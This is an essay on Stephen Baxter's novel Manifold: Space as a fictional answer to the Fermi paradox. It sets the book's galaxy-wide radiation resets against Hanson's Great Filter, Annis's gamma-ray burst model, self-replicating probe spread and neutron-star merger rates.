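# Stephen Baxter's Manifold: Space as a fictional answer to the Fermi paradox

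## The novel and the question it sets out to answer

*Manifold: Space*, a science fiction novel by the British writer Stephen Baxter, is about the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the argument that aliens should have spread across the Galaxy by now and the absence of any sign of them. In the novel, intelligent life is common, but a recurring astronomical disaster destroys it before it can mature. HarperCollins published the book in Britain as *Space: Manifold 2* in August 2000, according to both the trade magazine Locus and Baxter's website. Del Rey published the American edition in January 2001.

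Baxter was born in Liverpool in 1957. He earned a degree in mathematics at Cambridge and a doctorate in aeronautical engineering, taught for a while, and worked in industry until he could make a living from his novels. The SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* ranks him with Greg Bear and Gregory Benford among the most successful modern writers at combining space opera with hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science.

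*Space* comes between *Time* (1999) and *Origin* (2001) in the Manifold series. The three novels share a hero, the former astronaut Reid Malenfant, but each is set in a separate universe with its own facts about alien life, so a reader can start with any of them. In *Time* humanity is alone, in *Space* intelligent life arises all over the Galaxy but something keeps destroying it, and in *Origin* aliens exist but are hiding. A collection of related stories, *Phase Space*, followed in 2002, and Baxter returned to Malenfant in the *World Engines* novels of 2019 and 2020.

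### From magazine stories to a novel

In his 2001 essay "The Roots of Manifold", available on his official website, Baxter describes how the series began. In 1987 he drafted a story with the working title "Burster", but he was never happy with it and put it aside. Two of its ideas stayed with him. One was a race of aliens with fairly modest technology who teleported around the Galaxy. The other was a mission to a periodically exploding neutron star, the very dense remnant of a collapsed massive star.

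Baxter went back to the draft in 1995 and began selling linked stories to the American magazine *Science Fiction Age*. He called their setting the "Saddle Point" universe. In the finished novel, Saddle Point gateways teleport travellers between stars no faster than light. The Locus index for 1984 to 1998 lists nine short stories and a novella in the series between July 1996 and May 1998. All nine short-story titles reappear as chapter titles in *Space*, including "Gaijin", "Triton Dreamtime" and "Fusion Summer", which is a heavily rewritten version of the earlier "Burster". Baxter said in a 1999 interview, reprinted on the *About the Author* page of his official website, that the stories "emerged like chapters of a novel".

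After a couple of years, a gap in the background began to bother Baxter. His aliens had nothing better than gates that worked at the speed of light, and he hadn't explained why nobody had built a warp drive or what was keeping them all so backward. He realised that this had led him indirectly to Fermi's question, and that one answer would solve both puzzles: perhaps "Something Heavy regularly slams us all back down to pond life".

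Baxter had already filled his Galaxy with aliens when he turned to the Fermi paradox, so he had to explain why it still seemed silent. The empty universe of *Time* came from an outline for an end-of-time novel that he had written in 1993 and abandoned. He connected it to the Saddle Point material by using the same characters in both, in parallel universes.

### Malenfant's argument

Baxter (2000), in *Space*, makes the case for the paradox in a prologue, where Malenfant addresses an audience that has heard him campaign for space travel before. Without the jokes and the childhood memories, his speech comes to four premises:

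1. Life starts early and spreads. On Earth it appeared almost as soon as the rocks cooled and the oceans gathered, and then it went as fast and as far as it could. The Galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, so the same thing should have happened in a great many places.
2. Slow ships are enough. Craft that reach only a fraction of the speed of light, which Malenfant thinks people could easily start building now, could colonise the Galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, or 100 million at the outside.
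3. The Galaxy is about a hundred times older than that. There has been time for somebody to colonise it over and over again.
4. Nobody sees any trace of this. There are no radio signals, no shells around stars and no ruins, and the solar system looks untouched.

The timescales are the strongest part of the argument. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so colonists who take 100 million years to cross it average one thousandth of the speed of light, including stops. Even if Malenfant's upper figure were ten times too low, the crossing would take a billion years, about a tenth of the Galaxy's age.

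His inference from life's early start is much weaker. The economist Robin Hanson explained why in *The Great Filter* (1998) with an example. Somebody has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails. But in the rare attempts that succeed, the one-hour lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the two hardest take about 0.24 hours each, so someone who looked only at the successes could not tell the ten-hour lock from the hundred-hour one.

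Human beings are like the successful lock-picker, since nobody would be here to look back if one of the steps had taken too long. Hanson estimates that life began within half a billion years of the Earth's cooling and that a hard step typically takes about 0.3 billion years, so the origin of life may well have been a hard step. Life could therefore have started early on Earth and still be extremely rare elsewhere. Baxter can make life common in his fictional Galaxy, but Malenfant has not shown that it is common in the real one.

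Malenfant also overstates the radio evidence. He says that present telescopes could detect a civilisation no more advanced than ours anywhere in the Galaxy. That is plausible for a powerful beam aimed at Earth at the right moment, but ordinary broadcasts become too faint to detect beyond nearby stars. The lack of large engineering works is better evidence, and Hanson relies on it too. Astronomers would know by now if someone had dismantled Jupiter or restructured most of the asteroid belt. Hanson allows that much smaller colonies in the belt, where the aliens of *Space* are first discovered, could be hard to detect.

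### One survivor is enough

Malenfant runs through the familiar explanations for the paradox. Civilisations may destroy themselves through nuclear war or ecological collapse, killer robots may travel between the stars and wipe out young cultures, or somebody may be keeping Earth in quarantine or in a zoo. He calls these "filtering mechanisms" and believes none of them, because any such mechanism would have to work "for every race in this huge Galaxy of ours".

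The explanation must apply to every race because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. Each new colony can found others, so one race could spread everywhere in at most 100 million years, or one per cent of the Galaxy's age, even if every other race failed. For Malenfant, colonisation isn't even necessary, since one race broadcasting "some Eetie version of The Simpsons" would be enough to break the silence.

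This standard is strict. Suppose that a million civilisations have arisen, and that each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of escaping whatever stops the rest. Although the mechanism works 99.999 per cent of the time, ten civilisations escape on average, and the chance that none does is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.005 per cent. Nuclear war therefore looks like a poor candidate, because it would have to break out on every world, for local reasons each time.

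If a disaster strikes the whole Galaxy at once, the fates of its civilisations are no longer independent, and one event can account for all the failures. Baxter's "Something Heavy" is a disaster of this kind, so it could pass a test that the rest of Malenfant's list fails. However, it must also return before any civilisation finishes spreading.

Hanson had named the general obstacle the Great Filter some years before the novel appeared. It is whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. He divides the path to such a civilisation into nine steps: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and finally an explosion of colonies. Nobody seems to have completed the path, so at least one step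 must be far less probable than it looks.

Hanson is nearly as strict as Malenfant about what counts as an explanation. Some astronomers had suggested that advanced societies lose their urge to expand. Hanson replied that this could explain a substantial part of the filter only if societies in situations like ours almost always lost that urge. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at humanity's stage avoids nuclear or ecological ruin, and he noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. He guessed that the greatest obstacles lie in the evolution of life and intelligence, where Malenfant sees hardly any obstacle.

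The similarity between "filtering mechanisms" and "Great Filter" hints at influence but does not prove it. Baxter does not mention Hanson in "The Roots of Manifold", and the argument was already decades old when both men took it up.

### The story and its reception

The novel begins in 2020, when Nemoto, a young researcher at a Japanese base on the Moon, tells Malenfant that she has infrared evidence of alien activity in the solar system. Machine-like aliens are working in the asteroid belt, and people come to call them the Gaijin, Japanese for "foreigner". Years later Malenfant flies to a Saddle Point gateway, steps through to Alpha Centauri and runs out of air. The Gaijin save him and send him farther and farther away, while centuries pass at home. Kirkus Reviews (2000) summarised what happens there: the Gaijin trade with humanity, and Nemoto finds that vanished aliens altered many bodies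 in the solar system long ago. The Crackers, colonists who make stars explode, are approaching. The Gaijin know that new civilisations constantly appear, spread and collapse before maturing.

Malenfant ends up in agony at the core of the Galaxy, on a sail attached to a neutron star. Baxter also opens the story with this scene. Tropedia's fan-written page *Manifold Space* explains that colliding neutron stars periodically sterilise the Galaxy of complex life, and that the sail is meant to prevent one such collision. It adds that another collision will come first, too soon for anyone to stop, and that an epilogue set a billion years later suggests the plan worked.

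Baxter's disaster has a real counterpart, the gamma-ray burst. This is a flash of high-energy radiation, lasting seconds or minutes, from a collapsing massive star or two merging neutron stars.

Reviewers liked the novel's ideas but had doubts about its characters, plot and pacing. Kirkus Reviews told readers to forget "such conventional novelistic virtues as characters, linear plotting", but recommended the book for its puzzles and extrapolations. Publishers Weekly (2001), reviewing *Space*, admired its originality but found suspense hard to maintain over centuries, and said Baxter explores only the scientific motives of his large cast. Christian Sauvé, in a review of *Manifold: Space*, thought the most powerful moments came in the middle and the story weakened afterwards.

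Sauvé also took the book's lesson to be that fear and competition for resources drive each civilisation to wipe out the others. That fairly describes much of the plot, but in "The Roots of Manifold" Baxter names the recurring disaster as his answer and does not mention wars between colonists. A reader who mainly remembers the Crackers could easily come away with the wrong answer.

### What Baxter himself believes

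Baxter wrote three novels with three incompatible answers, so he does not offer any one of them as his settled opinion. But he told James Palmer in a *Strange Horizons* interview that his "gut feeling is that it's absurd" to imagine a universe with no minds except humans. He was also fairly sure that no civilisation like ours exists on this side of the Galaxy's core. He concluded that "they" are out there but very strange, perhaps with goals quite unlike human ones. This puts him closer to *Space* than to *Time* on how common minds are, though *Space* explains the silence by repeated destruction rather than by strangeness.

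In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Baxter said that he now consciously returns to the paradox and has written academic papers on it for conferences on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, Baxter (2001) proposed that humanity may live inside an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual-reality display that makes the sky look empty. This idea meets Malenfant's test, because a false sky would hide every race, however many have survived. Based on the energy required, he estimated that a culture able to command the power of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing present-day civilisation. No conceivable machine could do the same for a human culture about 100 light-years across, so the simulation would fail if humans spread that far.

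Baxter was a Fellow of the British Interplanetary Society and a member of an oversight task group on SETI by the time Vector (2011), the journal of the British Science Fiction Association, published an interview with him. He described such work as a sideline to his fiction. In *Where Was Everybody?*, Baxter (2012) revisited the novelist Olaf Stapledon's 1948 talk to the British Interplanetary Society about a future community of worlds. Baxter asked why older races had not already built one.

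## Self-replicating machines and waves of colonists

Malenfant's argument depends on a cheap way of reaching billions of stars. In a lecture on the Moon in the novel's first chapter, he describes one, the self-replicating probe, which builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to further stars. It is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the theory of self-reproducing machines.

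In his lecture, Malenfant says the first probes can be slow, leaving the Sun on ion rockets, solar sails or anything else that people can afford. At a new star, each probe strips the system for raw material, builds more probes and launches them at much higher speed. The machines could even manufacture colonists on arrival, using cell synthesis and artificial wombs, which he expects to be cheaper than shipping people. Nobody in the novel can build such a probe yet, though one Japanese company has a partial prototype.

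The lecture is mostly about money. Malenfant assumes that the target system is uninhabited and its resources are therefore useless for any other purpose, so he counts them as free and would let the probes use them without restraint. The sender pays only for the first generation, and Malenfant puts the real cost of colonising the Galaxy below that of the Apollo programme. The physicist Frank Tipler had made the same point in 1980. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes him as writing that probes would go on to other stars "with no further expense to the original species".

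The resources are free to take only if nobody else needs them. Malenfant gives nearly the same speech in *Manifold: Time*, where humanity is alone and he can safely assume that other systems are empty. In *Space* that assumption is false, and others are targeting the solar system.

### Why distance soon sets the pace

A single ship visiting one star after another would take far too long to explore the Galaxy. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives the example of a ship that travels at a tenth of the speed of light between stars one light-year apart. It would need 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe, to visit a tenth of the Galaxy's stars.

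Suppose that every cube of space five light-years across contains one star, and that self-replicating probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so a trip to the next star takes 50 years. Each probe then spends 50 years building two copies, sends them to two new stars and stays where it is. The number of new probes therefore doubles every century.

| Generation | Years elapsed | Stars needed if doubling continues | Stars within reach |
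|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 63 | 520 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,047 | 4,200 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 8,191 | 7,200 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.1 million | 34,000 |
| 36 | 3,600 | 137 billion | 195,000 |

After 3,600 years, no probe can be more than 180 light-years from the start, so the probes cannot have reached nearly every star in the Galaxy, as continued doubling would imply. The doubling fails as early as the twelfth generation, when the probes need more stars than there are within 60 light-years.

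After that, only probes near the outer edge find unvisited stars, and the edge moves outward by five light-years a century. At that pace it crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 2 million years. Making ten copies instead of two would hardly shorten the time. Instant copying would only halve it, because travel takes up the other half. The astronomer Michael Hart also set an upper limit of 2 million years in 1975, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Tipler allowed 300 million years.

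Other assumptions give a thinner spread. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that if each probe makes two or three copies, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. Even a billion would leave about 99 stars in every 100 without one. A young wave could therefore easily miss the Sun, but it is much harder to see how a wave could miss it for a billion years.

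### The Gaijin and their gateways

In *Manifold: Space*, Nemoto finds the Gaijin while surveying asteroids for a mining company. Her infrared detectors pick up a string of bright sources in one of the Kirkwood gaps, bands of the asteroid belt that Jupiter's gravity has almost cleared. Each source gives off more heat than it receives from the Sun, which ordinary asteroids don't do. Malenfant immediately concludes that the heat comes from industry, but Nemoto wants firmer evidence, such as radio leakage.

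The location makes sense for a replicating probe. The probe needs energy, so it should stay fairly close to the Sun. It also needs raw material, which is hard to lift from the surface of a planet. The belt has plenty of loose rock, and a gap in it lowers the risk of collision.

Nemoto also sees that Malenfant's lecture implies a danger to the people already living in a target system, even if no one is hostile to them. A probe whose designers assumed the system was empty "could destroy our worlds without even noticing us".

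The Gaijin are milder than that. At first they take little interest in humanity, as Kirkus Reviews notes, and later they exchange goods and ideas with it. But they reach the asteroids first. Mark Olson, reviewing the book for the New England Science Fiction Association, points out that people arrive too late to claim the belt's riches and must settle for a resource-poor Moon.

Publishers Weekly calls the Gaijin self-duplicating robots, a description that also fits the probes in the lecture. According to the fan-written page on TV Tropes, however, the Gaijin are a species that evolved in an iron-based ecology. Nobody built them, so they have no distant owner who could call them off, and they still make errors each time they copy themselves.

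Their Saddle Point gateways work like real quantum teleportation, judging by the passage of the novel quoted on TV Tropes. A ship first delivers a receiver, which shares a linked quantum state with a transmitter back home. The transmitter measures the traveller together with its own half of the link, then sends the result as an ordinary signal. The receiver uses that result to turn its half into an exact replica of the traveller's original state. The traveller can't arrive before the signal, so travel is never faster than light. Because a slower ship must deliver each receiver, gateways cannot speed up the first wave into new territory.

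### Ruins that look like nature

Other colonists reached the solar system long before the Gaijin. In the synopsis from the American publisher, Penguin Random House, life once thrived on the Moon, Venus and even Mars, but died out many times. According to TV Tropes, Venus was hospitable until a species that farmed acid slowed the planet's rotation, set off a runaway greenhouse effect and broke up its moon to build ships.

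This overturns Malenfant's premise that the solar system is untouched. The solar system did look untouched, but he had no undamaged Venus to compare with the one he knew, so he mistook a ruined planet for a natural one. His other premises are strengthened, because life is common in the novel and colonists have reached the Sun repeatedly. Malenfant now has to explain why none of the colonists lasted.

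Nothing suggests that the real Venus is a ruin, and planetary scientists have natural explanations for its heat and slow rotation. Smaller traces of alien machines could be harder to rule out. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that asteroid mining by self-replicating probes would be difficult to distinguish from natural processes. Ellery proposes searching the Moon instead, where probes could have built nuclear reactors from local material. The reactors would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, and the probes might also have buried artefacts for a later civilisation to find.

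Few people have looked for alien probes. Around 1980 Robert Freitas searched the Lagrange points, where the combined gravity of the Earth and Moon can hold an object in place, and found nothing. Centauri Dreams suggests searching images from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter with AI models that have already identified debris from human missions. A dead probe under lunar dust could easily have escaped notice.

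### Could predators explain the silence?

If colonists keep vanishing, perhaps other colonists are killing them. The novelist Fred Saberhagen wrote a series about Berserkers, machines that roam the Galaxy exterminating life. David Brin, a scientist and novelist, discussed the idea in "The Great Silence", his 1983 survey of the debate about extraterrestrial intelligence. In this scenario there are no alien broadcasts or settlements because "all were killed shortly after discovering radio", a line that a reader quotes in the comments at Centauri Dreams.

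This explanation has an advantage over nuclear war because it requires only one careless or frightened species to build killer machines. The machines then spread by copying themselves, even if their builders die out.

Ellery explains why one civilisation might attack another by treating first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating, but civilisations that know nothing about each other have no such history, so Ellery concludes that destroying the other side is the better strategy. That conclusion assumes that the first strike ends the conflict. Attacking is much less attractive if the victim might have colonies that could strike back.

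Replicating machines were also at the centre of a dispute in the early 1980s, which neither side clearly won. Tipler argued that we are alone, because anyone else's probes would be here by now and we see none. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that this was solipsistic. Among other objections, they suggested that some civilisations might have built machines that prey on replicating probes. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, traces the disagreement to Sagan's reliance on the Copernican principle, that Earth is nothing special, and Tipler's reliance on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

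Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reports that Duncan Forgan found in 2019 that predation on self-replicating probes generally makes no meaningful difference to their number. This weakens Sagan and Newman's argument more than it weakens the Berserker scenario, in which the killers reach a young civilisation before it launches any probes.

Kipping's own model raises a problem for the Berserkers too. It covers anything that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us, whatever its motives. A galaxy escapes only if no such outbreak starts there and none arrives from elsewhere, so the fraction taken over by now is

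f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of outbreaks that could have reached a given galaxy, including any that began there. Half of all galaxies are lost when X is 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when it is 6.9. A tenfold increase in outbreaks is therefore enough to go from a half-filled universe to an almost completely filled one. If outbreaks spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, Kipping calculates that one per million galaxies would fill half the universe by today.

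If destructive colonists were common enough to silence everyone else, they would probably have prevented us from existing too. As Kipping acknowledges, this argument isn't conclusive, because observers can only find themselves in places that colonists haven't taken over. He also assumes that each takeover is permanent, whereas in *Space* the waves of colonists collapse, which leaves room for new species to evolve.

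### Why the Crackers are not the answer

To pass the prologue's test, predators must also miss nobody, so they need to be close to every young civilisation. Suppose the nearest killer machine is 40 light-years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light. It detects a civilisation's first radio signals 40 years late and takes another 400 years to arrive, which gives the civilisation 440 years to launch its own probes. A machine waiting in every system would remove that delay. But then there should be one in our solar system, and none has attacked us in more than a century of human radio transmissions.

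The Crackers don't come close to passing. The Gaijin have survived to prepare defences against them, and according to TV Tropes, humans destroy the Crackers' fleet over Mercury with a barrage of seed pods from genetically engineered plants.

They are also easy to detect, since an exploding star is visible across enormous distances. The British blurb, reproduced on Bookmate, describes alien races destroying worlds wherever telescopes point. Astronomers who could see that would no longer face the Fermi paradox in its original form. They would instead ask why there had been no sign of aliens until recently.

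The SF Encyclopedia's *Fermi Paradox* entry lists *Space* among stories in which any civilisation that draws attention to itself is liable to be wiped out. It groups the Crackers with Saberhagen's Berserkers, H. G. Wells's Martians and the Trisolarians of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*. This fairly describes the threat the Crackers pose in the plot. But they belong to the same generation of young species as the Gaijin and humanity, so they cannot have emptied the Galaxy before that generation appeared.

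As Olson explains, the recurring bursts of radiation wipe out self-replicating machines as well as higher life across the Galaxy. Baxter needs the bursts to destroy the machines too, because a single working replicator left from an earlier cycle could copy itself and fill the Galaxy long before the next burst.

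## Radiation bursts that reset life across the Galaxy

In *Space*, each burst of radiation from colliding neutron stars forces evolution to start again from simpler forms. The next burst threatens the Gaijin, the Crackers and humanity.

According to a passage on TV Tropes, apparently copied from the novel, the resets happen every few hundred million years. Olson's review gives the interval as "every hundred million years or so". In the passage, only a burst "powerful enough, or well-directed enough" to clear the whole Galaxy causes a reset. The passage calls the result "the equilibrium state for life and mind", with young species forever fighting their way outwards over the rubble of forgotten predecessors.

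The novel contains a small version of this cycle. Madeleine Meacher, another of its travellers, finds lichen-like creatures on a neutron star that draws hydrogen from a companion star. From time to time the hydrogen fuses and burns everything off the surface. The creatures survive as buried spores but never have enough time between fires to become complex. When Meacher stops the fires, the creatures spread to new ground but later die out, because they somehow needed the cycle.

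### Why everyone turns up at once

In the British blurb on Bookmate, Malenfant and Nemoto ask "why now?" because signs of intelligent life have suddenly appeared in every direction. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if each species had evolved on its own schedule. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) cites an estimate that the median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. That head start is 19 times as long as Malenfant's upper figure for colonising the Galaxy.

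A shared reset cancels the head start of older planets, because old and young planets start again within about 100,000 years of each other, the time radiation takes to cross the Galaxy. As a single cause, it also meets Malenfant's requirement that an explanation have no exceptions. Ćirković also prefers explanations with few independent causes, and uses a gamma-ray burst as his example.

However, a reset synchronises civilisations only loosely. If intelligence takes about 200 million years to evolve after a reset, a 1 per cent difference in that time between two planets puts one of them 2 million years ahead, long enough for fast self-replicating probes to cross the Galaxy. The reset explains why the novel's species belong to the same generation, but not why they reach the solar system within a few millennia of each other.

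### Annis's phase transition

The year before the novel appeared, an astrophysicist at Fermilab in Illinois published a scientific version of the idea. James Annis (1999), in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence*, assumed that every gamma-ray burst kills land life throughout its galaxy. Astronomers were seeing about 300 bursts a year from roughly a billion galaxies, or one per galaxy every 3 million years. Annis treated this as an average over cosmic history. He expected bursts to have been commoner when more stars were forming, so he let the rate fall exponentially:

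r(t) = r(0)e^(−t/τ)

Here r(t) is the rate of bursts in one galaxy at time t after the Big Bang, and τ is the time it takes the rate to fall to 37 per cent of its earlier value. Annis chose 2.5 billion years for τ. If T is the age of the universe and M is the mean interval over its whole history, the present interval is

M × (τ/T) × (e^(T/τ) − 1)

With M at 3 million years and T at 15 billion, the figure Annis used, this comes to 201 million years. He gives 220 million in some places and 200 million in others. Ten billion years ago the interval would have been less than 4 million years.

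Annis then estimated how long intelligence takes to evolve. Only life on land has to start again after a burst, so he ignored the billions of years before animals came ashore. Fish have had 500 million years without developing language or tools, and dinosaurs had about 200 million, but mammals produced humans within 70 million years of the dinosaurs' extinction. He suspected that complexity explained the difference, since birds and mammals have brains about ten times as heavy as those of fish and reptiles of the same body mass. He allowed 100 million years for sufficiently complex land animals to evolve and another 100 million for one of them to become intelligent.

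The total of 200 million years matches the present interval between bursts. In Annis's model, for most of the Galaxy's history bursts came far too often for intelligence to evolve. Once they became rare enough, intelligence could appear everywhere at about the same time. He called this a phase transition and compared it to water freezing as the temperature drops. Humanity would be living in the middle of this transition, and in another 100 million years civilisations would fill the Galaxy.

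The match depends heavily on the inputs. Cosmologists now put the age of the universe at 13.8 billion years, which shortens the present interval by a third. Small changes in τ, whose value Annis called only "plausible", affect the match even more.

| Age of the universe (billion years) | τ (billion years) | Present interval (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5 | 201 |
| 13.8 | 2.5 | 135 |
| 13.8 | 2 | 431 |
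| 13.8 | 5 | 16 |

Annis thought the bursts would probably not kill an advanced civilisation, so they could keep the Galaxy quiet only by preventing intelligence from evolving. As bursts become rarer, the silence ends permanently. In *Space*, intelligence evolves in every cycle and the bursts destroy starfaring species too. The novel's Galaxy is therefore full of ruins, though on Annis's account there should be hardly any.

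### Did Baxter take the idea from Annis?

The prologue's wording suggests that Baxter may have read Annis's paper. Annis writes that the solar system "appears primordial in the sense that" it bears no marks of mega-engineering. In the prologue, Malenfant says it "appears to be primordial, in the sense that it shows no signs" of great projects such as terraforming.

Stephen Baxter seems to have had the idea of the reset itself before Annis published. In the essay on his official website, he dates it to a couple of years after 1995 and names no scientific source. He could have found the idea elsewhere. The physicist Arnon Dar published "Life Extinctions by Neutron Star Mergers" in 1997, and that title is closer to Baxter's disaster than anything in Annis's paper.

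Even earlier, in 1981, J. N. Clarke (not the novelist Arthur C. Clarke) suggested that outbursts from the galactic core could devastate habitable planets throughout the Galaxy. In *Cosmic Irony*, Milan Ćirković (2003) credits Clarke with being the first to propose such a Galaxy-wide mechanism. He adds that astronomers seem to have abandoned the idea as they learned more about the core.

### Random bursts leave long gaps

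Annis compared two averages, but bursts don't keep to a timetable. If they occur at random with a mean interval of M, the chance that a gap lasts longer than t is e^(−t/M). With a mean of 220 million years, about 40 per cent of gaps exceed 200 million. The chance that five gaps in a row are all shorter is only about 8 per cent. To hold intelligence back for billions of years, random resets must come much more often than evolution needs:

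| Mean interval (million years) | Gaps longer than 200 million years | Expected number of such gaps in 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 40% | 18 |
| 100 | 14% | 14 |
| 50 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.02 |

Annis's falling burst rate means that bursts were more frequent in the past, which helps his argument, but not enough. By his own figures, between four and five gaps between bursts should already have reached 200 million years, and the first probably began more than 2 billion years ago. Since his bursts leave advanced civilisations alive, a single civilisation that became advanced during any of those gaps could have ended the silence permanently.

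Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a mailing-list message in March 1999. He called the paper thoughtful and said bursts could plausibly be part of the Great Filter. But he argued that if life appeared quickly in most systems, and civilisations expanded at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have colonised most of the universe by now unless something besides bursts had stopped them.

Baxter's version handles long gaps between bursts better, because the next burst removes any civilisation that spread during the gap. Its weakness is that a civilisation with starships may have time to fill the Galaxy before that burst arrives. With a mean interval of 220 million years, a new civilisation has a 63 per cent chance of avoiding a burst for the 100 million years that Malenfant allows for colonising the Galaxy, and a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one for 2 million years, which is enough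 for fast probes. Resets can explain why nobody survives from earlier cycles, but they can't stop the first civilisation of a new cycle from filling the Galaxy. The novel also needs its wars and collapses to prevent that.

### Ćirković's defence

Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, has defended a more general form of the phase-transition model. In *Cosmic Irony* he points out that gamma-ray bursts are only the strongest candidate for the hazard that resets life. The Sun's passages through the Galaxy's spiral arms may change the climate, and the Galaxy's tides may send comets towards the planets. The model needs the combined hazard from all these sources to affect most of the Galaxy and become rarer with time.

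He also explains why we should find ourselves living during the transition, even though it lasts only a small fraction of the Galaxy's history. Observers had no time to evolve before it, and after it others would already occupy the available worlds, so a new species would be as unlikely as an undiscovered stone-age tribe in present-day Europe.

Much of this work answers an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983 Carter noted that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of two of the lifetime of a star like the Sun. That is a surprising coincidence if the two times are unrelated. Carter explained it by proposing that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so it almost never appears, and when it does, it tends to appear late. Galaxy-wide resets would undermine this argument because planets would no longer evolve independently.

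Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, tested the reply with a simple simulation. They gave model planets a realistic range of ages and random evolution times, then subjected them to bursts whose rate fell exponentially. Each burst reset a planet with probability Q. They ran the model five times with Q at 0.5 and five times at 0.99. At 0.99, large groups of planets developed intelligence on closely related timescales.

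The simulation shows that resets can synchronise planets if nearly every burst affects nearly every planet. The researchers chose the value of Q, so the simulation doesn't show that real bursts do this. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) add local resets, such as the episodes when ice covered most of the Earth. These also weaken Carter's assumption of a fixed biological timescale, but they don't synchronise different planets.

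### How much harm a real burst does

The atmosphere stops gamma rays before they reach the ground, but the rays create nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone and so let in more of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Annis cites a calculation that halving the ozone layer would increase ultraviolet light at the most damaging wavelengths fiftyfold.

In 2005, Brian Thomas and colleagues modelled a burst about 6,500 light-years away that delivers 100 kilojoules of gamma rays to each square metre of Earth. In their model, ozone fell by a global average of 35 per cent and by up to 55 per cent at some latitudes, and a significant loss lasted more than five years. That could cause a mass extinction, but it would fall far short of sterilising the planet. Annis himself estimated that a burst at the Galaxy's centre would give Earth a tenth of the power it receives from the Sun for a few seconds. Over ten seconds,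 this adds up to 1.4 kilojoules per square metre, a seventieth of what Thomas and colleagues assumed.

Estimates of the lethal range vary widely, partly because researchers disagree about how much ultraviolet light is lethal. Vukotić and Ćirković rely on a calculation that a burst can kill organisms with complex cells up to about 46,000 light-years (14 kiloparsecs) away. At that range, one burst in the inner Galaxy could threaten most habitable planets. A burst with a range of 6,500 light-years would reach less than 2 per cent of the Galaxy's disc.

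Even a very powerful burst would miss most planets, because the radiation comes out in two narrow jets. If each jet spreads 10 degrees from its axis, the pair covers 1.5 per cent of the sky. Jets fired from the Galaxy's centre exactly along the plane of its disc would cover about a ninth of the disc, so no burst could be "well-directed enough" to hit everyone. Planets outside the jets are much safer. Haille Perkins and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a neutron-star merger endangers them only within about 36 light-years.

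Narrow jets don't change Annis's estimate of how often a burst points at any one planet, because astronomers only count the bursts that point at Earth. But the jets hit different planets at different times, so there is no common reset and the model loses the synchrony that made it attractive.

Hanson raised two further objections, that the far side of the planet would escape the flash and that water would protect life in the sea. Ćirković answers the first well by pointing out that ozone loss outlasts the burst and affects both hemispheres. However, his estimate that the loss lasts thousands of years is much longer than the recovery time Thomas and colleagues found. He adds that a later pulse of cosmic rays could penetrate kilometres of rock, but it is uncertain whether bursts produce enough of them.

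Ocean life is a harder problem for Baxter, whose premise requires complex life to die everywhere. According to TV Tropes, Malenfant visits a sunless planet where creatures live in the sea on geothermal heat. Losing an ozone layer would not harm them.

### How often neutron stars collide

Gravitational-wave detectors now measure these collisions directly, and the 2025 analysis of the fourth LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA catalogue puts the rate at between 7.6 and 250 neutron-star mergers a year per cubic gigaparsec. That volume holds roughly 10 million galaxies like ours, so the Milky Way should have one merger every 40,000 to 1.3 million years. Even at the lowest rate, more than 400 would have happened in the 540 million years since animals became abundant on Earth. An ordinary merger clearly doesn't reset life across the Galaxy, so Baxter's disaster would have to be exceptional.

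The fossil record also limits Annis's hypothesis. Plants and animals have lived on land continuously for more than 400 million years, so no burst has wiped them out in that time. If bursts occurred every 220 million years on average, the chance of a gap that long would be about 16 per cent. With an average of 135 million years, it would be 5 per cent. Prospect's *The universe is savage* argues more broadly that several bursts have probably occurred in the Galaxy since multicellular life evolved, and that life on Earth has survived them all. One or more may still have caused a mass extinction.

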